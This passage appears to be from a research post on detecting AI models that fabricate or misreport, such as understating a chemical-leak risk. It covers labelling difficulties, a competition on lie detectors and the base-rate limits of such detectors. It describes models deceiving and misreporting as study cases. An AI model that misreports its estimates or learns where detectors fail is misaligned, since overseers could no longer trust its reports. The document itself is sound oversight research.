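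Showing that a test has a low false-alarm rate takes many honest examples. If none of *n* independent honest sets fails the test, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.03% would take about 10,000 honest sets with no false alarms. Because sets from the same system can share errors, the auditor also needs many systems. Showing that fewer than 1% of honest systems have a serious quirk would take about 300 honest systems without one.

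Smith and colleagues argue that reliable examples of deception are hard to obtain, because labelling one requires a claim about what the model believes and wants. They identify three difficulties:

- A misleading answer may be a trained reflex. They discuss a model that learned to describe loan applicants of certain nationalities more critically, which might involve a plan to mislead or merely a habit.
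- A model may be playing a part. When one prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a guard hiding a security breach from the US president, it wrote stage directions about its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction.
- A prompt may change what the model believes. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it usually kept to that identity even after they told it to stop role-playing.

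The first difficulty matters less here, because a report can be fabricated without an intention to deceive. The other two still apply. If a system is prompted to treat a chemical plant as safe and reports a 5% risk of a leak instead of 30%, the prompt may have led it to misreport, or it may have changed what the system's processing supports.

Fine-tuning a model to misreport doesn't remove the problem, because the training might change the underlying estimate as well as the report. Smith and colleagues suggest that beliefs may be easier to verify when they affect more than what a model says. For instance, a system that reports a 5% risk but keeps choosing precautions that make sense only at 30% would be a better example than one that gives two different numbers.

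An auditor can create one kind of near-certain example of fabrication by putting a simple program between a model and its users. The program could divide every stated risk by six, or change one answer in 14, while keeping a record of the originals. If the original answers are honest, the altered ones are fabricated. This would show which alterations the pipeline can detect amid a real model's ordinary errors, but not whether systems that learn to misreport make the same kind of alterations.

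There is more direct evidence for other lie detectors, but that evidence has similar weaknesses. In August 2026, the research group EleutherAI described its entry in Aletheia's Quest, a competition in which 19 teams tried to detect lies by models from three families. The organisers labelled an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said when it was under no pressure to lie. This rule is sensible, but it assumes that the model's belief stays the same under pressure, an assumption that Smith and colleagues question.

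EleutherAI's main method had a smaller model read the conversation and judge whether the answer was deceptive. When compared on a randomly chosen lie and a randomly chosen honest answer, the lie got the higher deception score 92.6% of the time. Adding information from inside the model raised this to 94.5%. Both figures come from the competition's validation data, half of which was easy. The organisers' own baseline already scored 96.1% on one of the two datasets but was close to chance on the other.

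Many of the lies were also false statements about facts that the judging model could check, such as the capital of Wyoming. It has no such fact to check when it judges a 5% forecast of a leak. EleutherAI tested five detectors that read a model's internal activity, and each gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset.

A low base rate of lies is a problem for these detectors too. EleutherAI's better method had a balanced accuracy of 89%, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared. If both shares were 89%, a million answers with 1,000 lies among them would produce 890 true flags and 109,890 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct.

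Such a detector might be more useful as a second check on the 10,290 sets flagged by the joint test. If it had the same accuracy on those sets, and its errors were unrelated to the joint test's, it would leave 267 true flags and about 1,100 false ones, so about 20% of the remaining flags would be correct. But a system that is confused about a subject may both contradict itself and make statements that look like lies, and the two methods would then share many false alarms.
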